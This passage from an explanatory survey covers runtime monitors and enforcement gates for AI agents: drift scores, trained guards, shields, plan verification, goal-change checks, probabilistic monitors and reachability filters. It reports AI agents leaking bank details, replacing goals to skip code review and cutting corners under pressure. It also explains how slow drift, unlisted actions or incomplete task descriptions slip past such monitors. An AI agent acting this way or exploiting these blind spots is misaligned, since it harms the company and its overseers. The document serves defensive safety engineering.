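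Across 1,980 sessions with seven models, Bhardwaj's monitor detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without a contract missed, because those agents had no way to detect violations. The result therefore shows how often soft constraints were violated, not how well the score predicts harm. Measured drift stayed below 0.27. Frontier models recovered from 100% of soft violations, but the weakest recovered from as few as 17%, so recovery depends heavily on the model.

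### Comparing the run with the task

The auditor's leak was a departure from the task. The assistant had permission to read bank details and to send email, but nobody asked it to send the details. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor for this kind of departure, called RGE, which scores a run on role, goal and evidence. An assistant told to order printer paper would depart from its role by reading other departments' orders, from its goal by renegotiating the supplier's contract, and from the evidence by acting on a budget approval that nobody had given.

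Before the run starts, a language model lists what the agent must establish or complete to finish the task. At each step it fills in a fixed form about the latest action, including whether the action fits the agent's role and which open item it might complete. Ordinary code turns the form into three deviations between 0 and 1 and combines them in a weighted average. If all three exceed 0.4, the code adds a little more, because moderate departures in every respect can together amount to a different task. It also keeps a running total:

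*s(t) = γ × s(t − 1) + u(t)*

Here *u(t)* is the combined deviation at step *t*, and *γ* controls how quickly old deviations fade. Either a single large deviation or a series of smaller ones can raise an alarm. Since only the form comes from a language model, an auditor can replay the rest of the calculation and find which deviation caused the alarm.

RGE's test data avoid the main weakness of SafetyDrift's. He and colleagues started from 80 tasks in desktop computing, financial analysis and hospital databases. They had a normal run for each task and built 81 variants that began the same way and then drifted, so the task category can't separate good runs from bad ones. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, RGE's F1, which combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was above 93% in all three areas. At least 95.8% of normal runs in each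 area raised no alarm. When He and colleagues gave the monitor a different task description for an unchanged run, the run's score rose almost every time.

However, they created the drifting runs to fit the three headings that RGE measures, so drift that arises naturally may be harder to classify. They also tested 87 runs with a less visible problem, in which the agent appeared to make progress but relied on weak evidence, left required work undone or carried on after finishing. Across the three areas and three models, the median F1 on these runs was only 18.2%, and scores ranged from 0 to 98.4%.

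The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that a task is finished, so anything the agent does afterwards stands out. In financial analysis and database queries, the agent mostly reads and reasons, so a useful recheck of a figure looks much like a pointless one, and no threshold can separate them. Drift is easier to detect in the purchasing assistant if the gate can read order and payment statuses from the supplier and the bank, because these show when a job is complete.

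### Guards trained on complete runs

Another approach is to train a model on many runs labelled safe or unsafe so that it learns what the unsafe ones have in common. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two connected models. The first compresses the whole trace into a summary of 16 learned vectors. The second reads the original trace and this summary, then outputs a probability that the run is unsafe. Keeping the original matters because the compression may drop a detail, such as a changed account number.

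On three benchmarks, TRACE was between 0.8 and 14.6 percentage points more accurate than the same base models with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was smallest on the benchmark with the shortest runs, which fits the idea that the summary helps connect distant steps. When Hong and colleagues lengthened the context on a fourth benchmark, TRACE's safety rate fell from 79% to 76%, while that of MAGE, a monitor that updates a written memory after each step, fell from 78% to 55%. Such a memory can discard an early detail before its importance becomes clear in later steps.

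Older guard models do badly on long runs. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a benchmark of 1,000 completed runs with an average of 49 tool calls, compared with two to seven in earlier collections. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, both built for chat, classified about 60% of these runs correctly, but only because they labelled practically every run safe and about 60% of the runs were safe. Their F1 on unsafe runs was 0.0.

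The laboratory's own guards were between 75% and 81% accurate. The best of them made about half as many errors as a guard that calls everything safe. Two general-purpose open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did slightly better, at 83.4% and 82.2%. The trained guards are much smaller and cheaper to run, which matters if a gate has to call one before every action. The laboratory generated the benchmark and the training data with the same software, though from separate sources, so accuracy on a company's own runs could well be lower.

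These tests are also easier than a gate's task. TRACE and the AgentDoG2 guards judged each run after it was complete, with any harmful outcome included, whereas a gate has only the trace so far and the next action. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how long before the harm a guard would detect drift, and a model trained on complete runs may behave differently on a partial one. For this reason, the AgentDoG2 project trained a separate guard for individual steps.

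Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* that even an early warning from TRACE doesn't determine what the agent should do next. Their method feeds a compressed version of the trace into the agent's model before it generates each action. Attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns succeeded less than 8% of the time against this method, compared with 20 to 34% against the strongest competing defence. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model from a commercial provider can't use it.

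### Longer runs and slower changes

Drift matters more if agents become less reliable as their work goes on. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated work scenarios, in which another model played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners. The agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs overall, but in 71.5% of runs in scenarios about instability over many steps and 67.7% in those about objectives that shift under pressure. The rate was lower where the boundary was explicit, for example when somebody had told the agent to stop.

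Those runs lasted at most four turns, so the high rates reflect steady pressure more than length. Jia and colleagues also ran 180 of the scenarios with up to ten turns, which tests the effect of length more directly but is still short for an agent that works all day. Such runs are also hard to label. In the validation, two people who judged the same run agreed in 80% of cases, and GPT-5.4, the main judge, agreed with people in 78.1%. With this much disagreement, a detector's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the researchers chose.

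Some drift may begin much too late for any of these tests to reveal it. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which drift typically began after 73 interactions, and between 52 and 114 in the middle half of cases. SafetyDrift's longest run had 25 steps. If steps and interactions are comparable, its matrix is based entirely on behavior from before this slower drift would begin.

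Slow changes can also escape a continuous monitor. In RGE's formula, a constant deviation *u* makes the running total level off at *u / (1 − γ)*. If *γ* is 0.8 and the assistant departs from its task by 0.05 at every step, the total never exceeds 0.25, however long the run lasts. A *γ* closer to 1 would catch this, but harmless deviations would then accumulate too. The comparison with a reference period has a similar weakness if the operator regularly updates the reference, because the latest small change becomes part of the reference each time.

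A classifier can also misjudge unfamiliar actions. Suppose the company gives its assistant a shared folder that suppliers can open. If the classifier treats saving to that folder as ordinary file writing, it will leave the run at the mild level even after the assistant saves the bank details where outsiders can read them. A score that compares the run with its task can miss violations when the task description is incomplete. If another agent passed on the job but left out a spending limit, the assistant can exceed the limit without departing from the task it received.

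### Whether a safe way out remains

*SafetyDrift* calls a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. In communication tasks, the mild level meets this threshold. But the probability only describes what agents usually did after reaching that level. After the purchasing assistant saves its working file, its score is high, but it can still easily finish safely by leaving out the bank details, asking the auditor what is needed, or stopping.

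The opposite can happen with the €2,700 machine. The supplier won't cancel after the first instalment, which leaves no way to follow both rule B and rule C. Yet first instalments are routine, and most in past runs will have caused no trouble, so a score learned from those runs would probably stay low. More training data would improve the estimate of how often such purchases go wrong, but to find that this one has no acceptable ending, a check would have to combine the cap, the deadline and the supplier's refusal, and work through the actions still open to the assistant.

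## Checking which outcomes remain possible in a finite model

A gate can enforce some rules without looking ahead. Only a payment can break rules A and B, and the gate can refuse any payment, so it can prevent a violation even at the last moment. For such rules, looking ahead only gives earlier warning and leaves fewer tasks half done. Without rule C, for example, the assistant could send two €900 instalments for the €2,700 machine before the gate blocked the third. This would break no rule, but the company would have spent €1,800 on a machine it couldn't finish paying for that day.

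A safety check must look ahead when a violation can occur without any action for the gate to refuse. This happens when the world changes by itself or when an earlier step has created an obligation. Rule C involves both, because placing an order creates a duty to pay for it or cancel it, and the deadline then approaches whatever the assistant does.

### Events that a gate cannot refuse

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), added this distinction to Schneider's theory of monitors. They divide events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and observable ones, which it can only record. A clock tick is only observable. They compare two policies:

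- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the login policy by refusing the login that would complete a violation. It can't enforce the delivery policy, because a clock tick completes the violation and the monitor can't prevent a clock tick. Schneider's limit in seconds is unenforceable for the same reason.

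In general, every violating run must have a bad prefix that ends in an event the monitor can refuse. An engineer can test each rule by identifying the event that would complete a violation and checking whether the monitor can refuse it. For rule C, that event is the clock reaching 17:00.

Some gates can also cause events. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) classifies events by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or do neither. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) uses similar labels to work out which data-protection rules software can enforce. If the purchasing gate holds the credentials for the bank and the supplier, its powers look like this:

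| Event | Can the gate prevent it? | Can the gate cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| New order | Yes | Yes, but it has no reason to |
| Start of a payment | Yes | Yes |
| Cancellation | Yes | Yes, until 16:30 |
| Clock reaching 17:00 | No | No |

A gate that can only block events must refuse every order to guarantee rule C, because the assistant may place an order and then do nothing. If the gate can also cancel orders, it can allow them and cancel any still open shortly before the cut-off. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer of this kind, which inserts an event just before the next clock tick if the system has not produced one.

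### Working backwards from 17:00

To decide which orders to allow and when to cancel, the gate must compute at which times the assistant can still be sure of avoiding a violation on an open order. For a single order, it can divide the afternoon into 15-minute steps and work backwards from the deadline. At each step the assistant can wait, start the payment or cancel. A state is lost if the assistant can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation, so any state in which the order is still open at 17:00 is lost. The gate then moves back one step at a time and marks a state as lost if every action there leads to a lost state.

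- At 16:45, waiting leaves the order open at 17:00, a payment would clear at 17:30, and the supplier refuses cancellations. The state is lost.
- At 16:30, waiting leads to the lost state at 16:45, and a payment would clear at 17:15. Cancelling still works, so the state is not lost, but only one action is safe.
- At 16:15, a payment clears exactly at 17:00, cancelling works, and waiting leads to 16:30, where cancelling still works. All three actions are safe.

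| Time | Wait | Start payment | Cancel | State of an open order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Not lost |
| 16:15 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Not lost |
| 16:30 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Not lost |
| 16:45 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Refused by supplier | Lost |
| 17:00 | – | – | – | Forbidden |

The gate allows an action only if the action can't lead to a lost state. If the assistant proposes a new order at 16:35, the gate refuses it because it has to round the time up to 16:45, when having an open order is a lost state. If the gate rounded down to 16:30, it would wrongly treat the order as one that could still be cancelled.

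The table also shows when a timer should cancel unpaid orders. After 16:15 a payment can no longer clear in time, so there is no benefit to leaving an unpaid order open. Cancelling at 16:16 instead of 16:30 leaves 14 minutes to try again if the supplier's website is down.

In general, let *F* be the set of forbidden states. The computation starts with *L₀ = F* and repeats:

*Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ∪ {states where every available action has at least one outcome in Lₖ}*

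The check stops when a round adds nothing new, which must happen eventually because the model has finitely many states. The words "at least one outcome" matter when an action can turn out in several ways. If a payment takes 30 to 45 minutes, one started at 16:30 may clear exactly at 17:00, but the assistant can't be sure it will, so the check does not count that payment as a way out.

The same computation handles rules that interact. For the €2,700 machine, the state must include the time, the amount already paid to the supplier today, the amount still owed and whether the supplier still accepts a cancellation. Paying the first instalment would leave the assistant unable to satisfy both rule B and rule C. The resulting state is therefore lost, so the gate blocks the first instalment at 10:00, four hours before a monitor for rule B would have blocked the third. The assistant can still cancel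 the order.

However, the gate would have let the assistant place this order, because the assistant could still have cancelled it safely. This kind of check prevents violations but doesn't test whether the task can succeed. An engineer could also prevent pointless orders by running a second search for states from which the assistant can still pay in full.

Each fact added to the state multiplies the number of possible states. With 33 points in time, 2,502 values for the day's total and a cancellation flag, a single supplier has 165,132 states before counting the amount owed. A computer can handle that many easily, but if a rule linked ten suppliers, their daily totals alone would have about 10³⁴ combinations. The engineer would then have to find a smaller summary, such as one total for all ten.

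### Possible, likely and unavoidable violations

A violation is *possible* for an order open at noon and *unavoidable* for one still open at 16:45. Between those times, it may be *likely*. If the assistant has usually failed to deal with orders it left until 16:20, an order still open then will probably lead to a violation, even though a single cancellation would prevent it.

A likely violation justifies a reminder or a closer look. To prevent a violation, the gate has to act one step before it becomes unavoidable, while a safe action still exists. The methods below differ mainly in which of the three they compute.

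### Shields as games against the environment

A shield computes the unavoidable cases by treating the agent's situation as a game. In the game used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the model, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if it never enters a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment chooses, and all other states are lost.

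Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore let in up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by up to 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both limits come from solving a game with 602 states and are not written into the rules.

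A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action afterward and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. This would suit a language model, which could propose "pay the invoice, otherwise cancel the order" so that the shield would not have to choose a replacement itself.

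They prove that a shield never leaves the agent without a safe action and that it interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model and the observations so far could turn that action into a violation. The resulting strategy is *maximally permissive*, which *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) defines as allowing every action that belongs to some winning strategy. What the shield allows still depends on the model. In one state of the tank example, the shield forbids closing the valve because the model permits the water level to fall, even though the level might stay constant.

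### Verifying a whole plan before it runs

A game covers everything the agent might do, but if the agent commits to a written plan, a verifier only has to examine the paths in that plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages. In CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. A second model, without access to tools, extracts values such as email addresses from untrusted text. CaMeL checks each call as the program runs, while CaMeLoT checks the program before any tool runs.

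Take this plan for the purchasing assistant:

```
order = place_order("printer paper")
invoice = read_invoice(order)
if invoice.amount <= 1000:
    pay(order)
```

CaMeLoT would turn the program into a finite set of states, one for each point in it. It labels each state with the tool called there, the tools called earlier on the path and the origin of each argument. The amount on the invoice is unknown before the run, so the verifier treats both branches of the *if* as possible. It likewise lets each loop continue or end at any round.

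A program called a model checker then tests every path against rules written in a temporal logic. The logic has separate phrases for "on every path" and "on some path", so a rule can require that something happens or only that it can happen. The rule here could be that *on every path, whenever the plan places an order, it later pays or cancels that order*. The plan fails, and the model checker returns the path on which the invoice exceeds €1,000 and the plan ends with the order open. CaMeLoT describes this path to the language model, which can repair the plan by adding a cancellation.

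This is a liveness property, which a gate can't enforce. The verifier can check it because it has the whole program, including the point where each path ends. The check shows that the plan calls *pay* or *cancel* on every path, but it can't determine whether the payment clears by 17:00 or the supplier accepts the cancellation, because the model has no clock and treats tools as black boxes.

In their first experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce, before the run, the policies that CaMeL enforces on AgentDojo during it. They could express 22 of the 28 policies this way. The others depend on facts that exist only later, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment. They then compared CaMeL with their own system, CaMeLoT, on 97 ordinary tasks without attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The two systems agreed on 59 of the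 other 75. CaMeLoT accepted nine plans that CaMeL rejected, which is harmless when CaMeL still checks the run afterwards. It rejected seven of the 49 plans that CaMeL accepted, likely because it marks a value as untrusted whenever its origin is uncertain. The experiment did not let the model repair rejected plans, so CaMeLoT may block fewer tasks in practice.

The second experiment used an agent that handles security alerts. One rule required it to confirm which computer was affected before disconnecting it, and another required it to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the experiment shows the range of violations CaMeLoT can catch but doesn't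 measure how often real plans break such rules. CaMeLoT also caught the unsafe plans that a language model wrote in four further tests.

They also derived rules from the user's request, so that a plan that did nothing would fail. A model picked requirements from a fixed list of forms, such as "after checking the transactions, changing the password must remain possible", and ordinary code translated them into logic. The model identified exactly the right state-changing tools for 85 of the 97 tasks. If it missed a tool, the verifier would not flag a plan for leaving that tool out.

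### Checking every change to the agent's goals

A plan verified at the start of a run may have to change when something unexpected happens. Agents that work for hours add subgoals, replace failed ones and hand work to other agents. Zhu and Wang check each such change before it takes effect.

The agent works under a contract, which lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use, its outstanding obligations and the condition for finishing. To change a goal, the agent must submit all the action sequences that the new goal would permit. Let *t* be the trace so far and *K* this set of possible futures. The checker accepts the change only if, for every prefix *v* of every sequence in *K*, *t* followed by *v* is permitted and *v* can't lead to a forbidden state. It also rejects changes that would give a subgoal more resources than its parent, drop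 an obligation or replace the finishing condition with an easier one. After the checker accepts a change, the gate allows only actions that fit a sequence in *K*.

In the failed deployment described earlier, the agent selects unreviewed code and then replaces its goal with "production responds", which omits the review. A monitor that checks only the history would not flag a violation until the agent routed traffic to the code. Zhu and Wang's checker rejects the new goal because it permits a future that leads to the forbidden state, and the agent learns this while it can still plan a review.

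This test is stricter than a shield's. A shield allows an action if at least one safe way to continue remains, and later steers the agent onto it. Zhu and Wang require *every* listed future to be safe. The agent can meet this requirement by listing fewer futures, since the gate then restricts it to those futures. But neither the list nor the gate makes the agent act. An assistant that has declared "order, then pay or cancel" can still sit idle until 17:00, so rule C would also need the timer.

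Separate subgoals can be harmless individually but not together. If one subgoal pays a supplier €1,500 and another pays the same supplier €1,500, each stays within the daily cap and both together break it. Before the agent may run them side by side, the checker goes through every order in which their actions could interleave. For subgoals with *ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ* actions, there are up to

*(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! × … × ℓₘ!)*

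such orders. Two subgoals with three actions each have 20, while three with four actions each have 34,650. The implementation stops at 4,096 and returns "indeterminate", which blocks the change. Fixing the order of some actions in advance keeps the number down.

In the 48 harmful test runs, the checker refused 43 and suspended five until the agent obtained a fresh approval. In 38 of these runs, it rejected the change of goal before the agent had taken any action that the gate controls. All 48 harmless counterparts finished. The median decision took 0.08 milliseconds. Zhu and Wang built these cases to exercise the mechanism, and the cases contain only 25 distinct structures, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the implementation follows the theory. The test agents also submitted their goals in the required format, and the study did not measure how well a language model can list its own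 possible futures.

### Estimating the chance of staying safe

Exact methods treat unlikely outcomes the same as likely ones. In a house or on a road, almost every state has some path to an accident, so a shield that blocked every action that could lead to one might leave the agent few options. To avoid this, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield that computes the risk of each action from a learned model of the surroundings and blocks actions above a limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield can allow the best one available.

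*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such shields on an agent that learns to cross slippery ground next to lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually performed reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. The software generated the shield's model directly from the simulated world, so the model was very unlikely to be wrong. A purchasing assistant won't have that advantage.

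In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents. Three of them had developed AgentSpec, whose rules fire only when a violation is imminent. Their example is a household robot that is boiling water when its user asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each task is harmless by itself, and the robot breaks the rule only if it stays away for more than ten minutes with the stove still on.

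ProbGuard describes the situation with a few true-or-false statements, called predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each state is a combination of true and false values for these predicates. In the forbidden state, the stove is on, the robot is not in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain by counting the transitions between states in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

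A short recording may not include every move that can happen, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every physically possible move. If a state was visited 184 times and had three possible moves, a move that never occurred would get a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%, instead of zero.

During a run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the robot will stay out of the forbidden state from then on. If this probability falls below a threshold *θ*, ProbGuard intervenes, so a higher *θ* makes the monitor stricter. For example, with *θ* = 0.9 and a probability of 0.86, it adds a warning to the model's prompt containing the rule, the current state and the risky move. The model can then have the robot turn off the stove before leaving. In a stricter mode, ProbGuard ends the task instead.

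### ProbGuard on the road and in the household

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code and contains no language model. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. For these they added a countdown to the state, with one value for each tenth of a second, so that missing the deadline became an ordinary forbidden state. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The table shows the average warning in seconds:

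| Rule in the scenario | *θ* = 0.3 | *θ* = 0.5 | *θ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Avoid a collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Stop at a red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid a collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
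| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms on safe runs* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

The longest warning without false alarms was 15.84 seconds. Another setting gave a warning of 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run at that setting, so the result is little evidence of prediction. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. One came only 0.01 seconds ahead, too late for the car to use, because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

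The household experiment used SafeAgentBench with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model. Without a monitor, 40.63% of tasks ended unsafely and 59.38% succeeded. The last two columns compare each setting with those figures.

| Response | *θ* | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes remaining | Completions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 71.8% | 82.5% |
| End the task | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52.5% | 69.3% |
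| End the task | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 12.8% | 34.2% |
| End the task | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 34.6% | 80.4% |

Ending tasks at the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. A monitor that ended tasks at random would reduce unsafe behaviour and completions by the same proportion. ProbGuard did better at every setting, though only modestly at 0.3 and 0.5. Warning the model worked much better, reducing unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while preserving 80.4% of the robot's original completions. After a warning, the robot can often still finish the task safely, which a forced stop rules out.

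### How far to trust the learned probabilities

ProbGuard has a formal guarantee that its estimated probability is close to the true one, given enough recorded runs. Keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would require between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario or task. They acknowledge that this is too few for the guarantee and say they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful anyway. The results suggest that they are in some scenarios, but a displayed probability of 0.86 may be far from the true value.

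The driving figures are also for a weaker guarantee, which assumes that a move absent from the recordings can't happen. The stronger guarantee can't be achieved because a car changes state in less than 0.1% of steps, so small errors in the probabilities of those changes have an enormous effect on the long-run result.

More recordings would not correct a poor choice of predicates. In the stove example, the only predicate about time is whether the limit has passed. The state after one minute on the porch is therefore the same as after nine, and the monitor gives the same probability for both. A separate state for each minute, like the countdown for traffic rules, would solve this, but each state would need its own data.

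The chain also reflects how one agent behaves, so its counts go out of date when an operator replaces the model. A shield for rule C would remain valid because it depends only on the bank, the supplier and the clock.

### Wrong states, wrong transitions and old data

Even exact methods share the more basic weakness that an answer correct for the model may be wrong for the world, where the gate applies it. If the state for the €2,700 machine doesn't record whether the assistant has sent an instalment, the check will still count cancellation as a way out after the supplier has stopped accepting it. Searching the model further won't reveal the omission.

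Wrong transitions are sometimes easier to detect. When Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield, they count any event that the model excludes as a win for the agent, because the shield's guarantee covers only worlds that fit the model. Such an event ends the guarantee, but it also proves that the model is wrong, so a gate can use it as an alarm. If the model says a payment clears within 45 minutes and it is still pending after 50, the gate should stop relying on payments and cancel the other open orders while the supplier still allows it.

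Even a correct model can give wrong answers if its data is out of date. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. She edits a required field after the agent has recorded the form as ready, so the record is out of date.

They also prove that, as with missing history, a guard must sometimes decide wrongly if two situations look the same to it but require different decisions. Suppose the supplier's system shows an order as "open" both before and after it ships, and the supplier refuses to cancel shipped orders. A sound gate must then assume that the order may have shipped and can't be cancelled, so it has to make sure that payment starts by 16:15. If the gate also read the shipping status, it could tell the two situations apart, and cancelling would again be an option before the order ships.

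That status can also change after the gate has read it. Zhu and Wang assign version numbers to the policy and the relevant facts, and any change to them suspends the agent until the checker reapproves its goals. In their tests, this caught all five runs that relied on outdated approvals. The method works only if the change reaches the component that keeps the version numbers. If the supplier ships the order at 16:05 but doesn't report it until 16:40, the gate will still treat the order as cancellable when the last chance to pay passes at 16:15.

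## Reachability checks for vehicles, robots and learned state spaces

The check for rule C could divide the afternoon into 15-minute steps and go through them one by one. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a check can't go through every state this way, but it still has to determine whether the car can avoid the forbidden state.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that it cannot steer around, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. A car at speed *v* with braking *b* needs a distance of *v² / 2b* to stop, which here is 400 / 10 = 40 metres. At 35 metres from the obstacle, the car has not hit anything yet, but it is already lost in the same sense as an order still open at 16:45, because it will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

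In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) define the backward reachable set as the states from which a collision is unavoidable exactly at the end of a chosen period, and the backward reachable *tube* as the states from which one is unavoidable at any time during the period. A safety check needs the tube because it must also cover collisions before the period ends. For this car, the tube contains every state in which the distance is too short for the speed: under 10 metres at 10 m/s, under 40 at 20 m/s and under 90 at 30 m/s.

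If wet patches can reduce braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², the car may need 50 metres to stop, and a cautious check has to assume that it will. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a game, much like the one used to compute a shield, in which one player controls the car and the other controls the disturbance. The disturbance can take any value within fixed bounds and may react instantly to each command. A car that is safe against such an opponent is also safe on any real road within the bounds, since a wet road does not react to the driver.

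### The value function and what it costs to compute

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns every state a number. Let *ℓ(x)* be the distance between state *x* and the nearest forbidden state, with negative values inside the forbidden region. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) gives the value function in this form:

*V(x, t) = inf over d, sup over u, of min { ℓ(x(s)) : t ≤ s ≤ T }*

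Here *u* is the control, *d* the disturbance and *T* the end of the period. The formula gives the closest approach to the forbidden region when the controller maximizes that distance and the disturbance minimizes it. The tube consists of the states where *V* is zero or less.

With braking fixed at 5 m/s², the value for the car is its distance minus *v² / 10*. At 35 metres and 20 m/s the value is −5, so the car is five metres short of the distance it needs to stop. At 45 metres and the same speed it is +5, but if braking can fall to 4 m/s², it is −5.

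A filter built on *V* can leave the driver in control while *V* is well above zero, then apply the brakes before *V* reaches zero. If the filter runs ten times a second, the car travels two metres between checks at this speed, so the filter has to start braking at least two metres early.

The standard method computes *V* by solving a differential equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each variable, a system described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points. Three cars, each with two coordinates and a heading, have nine variables and need 10¹⁸ points, which would take eight billion gigabytes to store at eight bytes each. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit at about five variables, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still says this exponential growth limits the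 classical method to small systems. Some larger systems can be split into parts that a computer can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues report doing this for a quadrotor drone with ten variables, but most systems can't be split so easily.

### Limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, avoid computing the reachable set. The engineer supplies a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge, and the controller may only use commands *u* that satisfy:

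*ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))*

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. On the right, *α* is an increasing function with *α(0) = 0*. This means *h* can fall quickly far from the edge but cannot fall at all once the system reaches it, so the system never crosses.

For the car, let *h* be the distance minus *v² / 10*, and let *α(h) = h*. If the car accelerates at *a*, then *h* changes at a rate of *−v − va/5*. At 20 m/s the condition becomes *−20 − 4a ≥ −h*, or *a ≤ h/4 − 5*:

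| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Permitted commands at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | Accelerate by up to 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | Hold speed or brake |
| 50 m | 10 | Brake by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | Brake by the full 5 m/s² |

The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the driver's. If the driver tries to hold a steady speed at 50 metres, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give a proof that a sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the system in the safe region. The controller also steers the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside.

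The difficulty is finding *h*. Distance alone does not work, because at 20 m/s it shrinks by 20 metres per second whatever the brakes do at that instant. If *h* were distance, a car travelling at 20 m/s would satisfy the condition until it was 20 metres away, long after a crash had become unavoidable. The function in the table works because it includes the stopping distance, but for a complicated machine nobody may know the equivalent formula.

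Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use simulation instead of the formula. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a fixed backup manoeuvre now, such as returning to level flight. The state counts as safe if the predicted path stays within all limits and ends in a condition that the aircraft can maintain. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

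The method was tested on a modified F-16 fighter jet in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and the area in which the jet could fly. The jet kept to every limit, even when the pilot tried to break one. The method treats a state as unsafe if the one manoeuvre it checks fails, even if another would succeed, so it can restrict the pilot more than an exact reachable tube would.

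### Overriding a faulty cruise controller

Many machines combine continuous motion with discrete commands such as "accelerate" and "cruise". *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* models them with hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, each with its own equations of motion and conditions for entering or staying in it. The enforcer predicts the motion within the current mode and can delay, suppress or insert commands.

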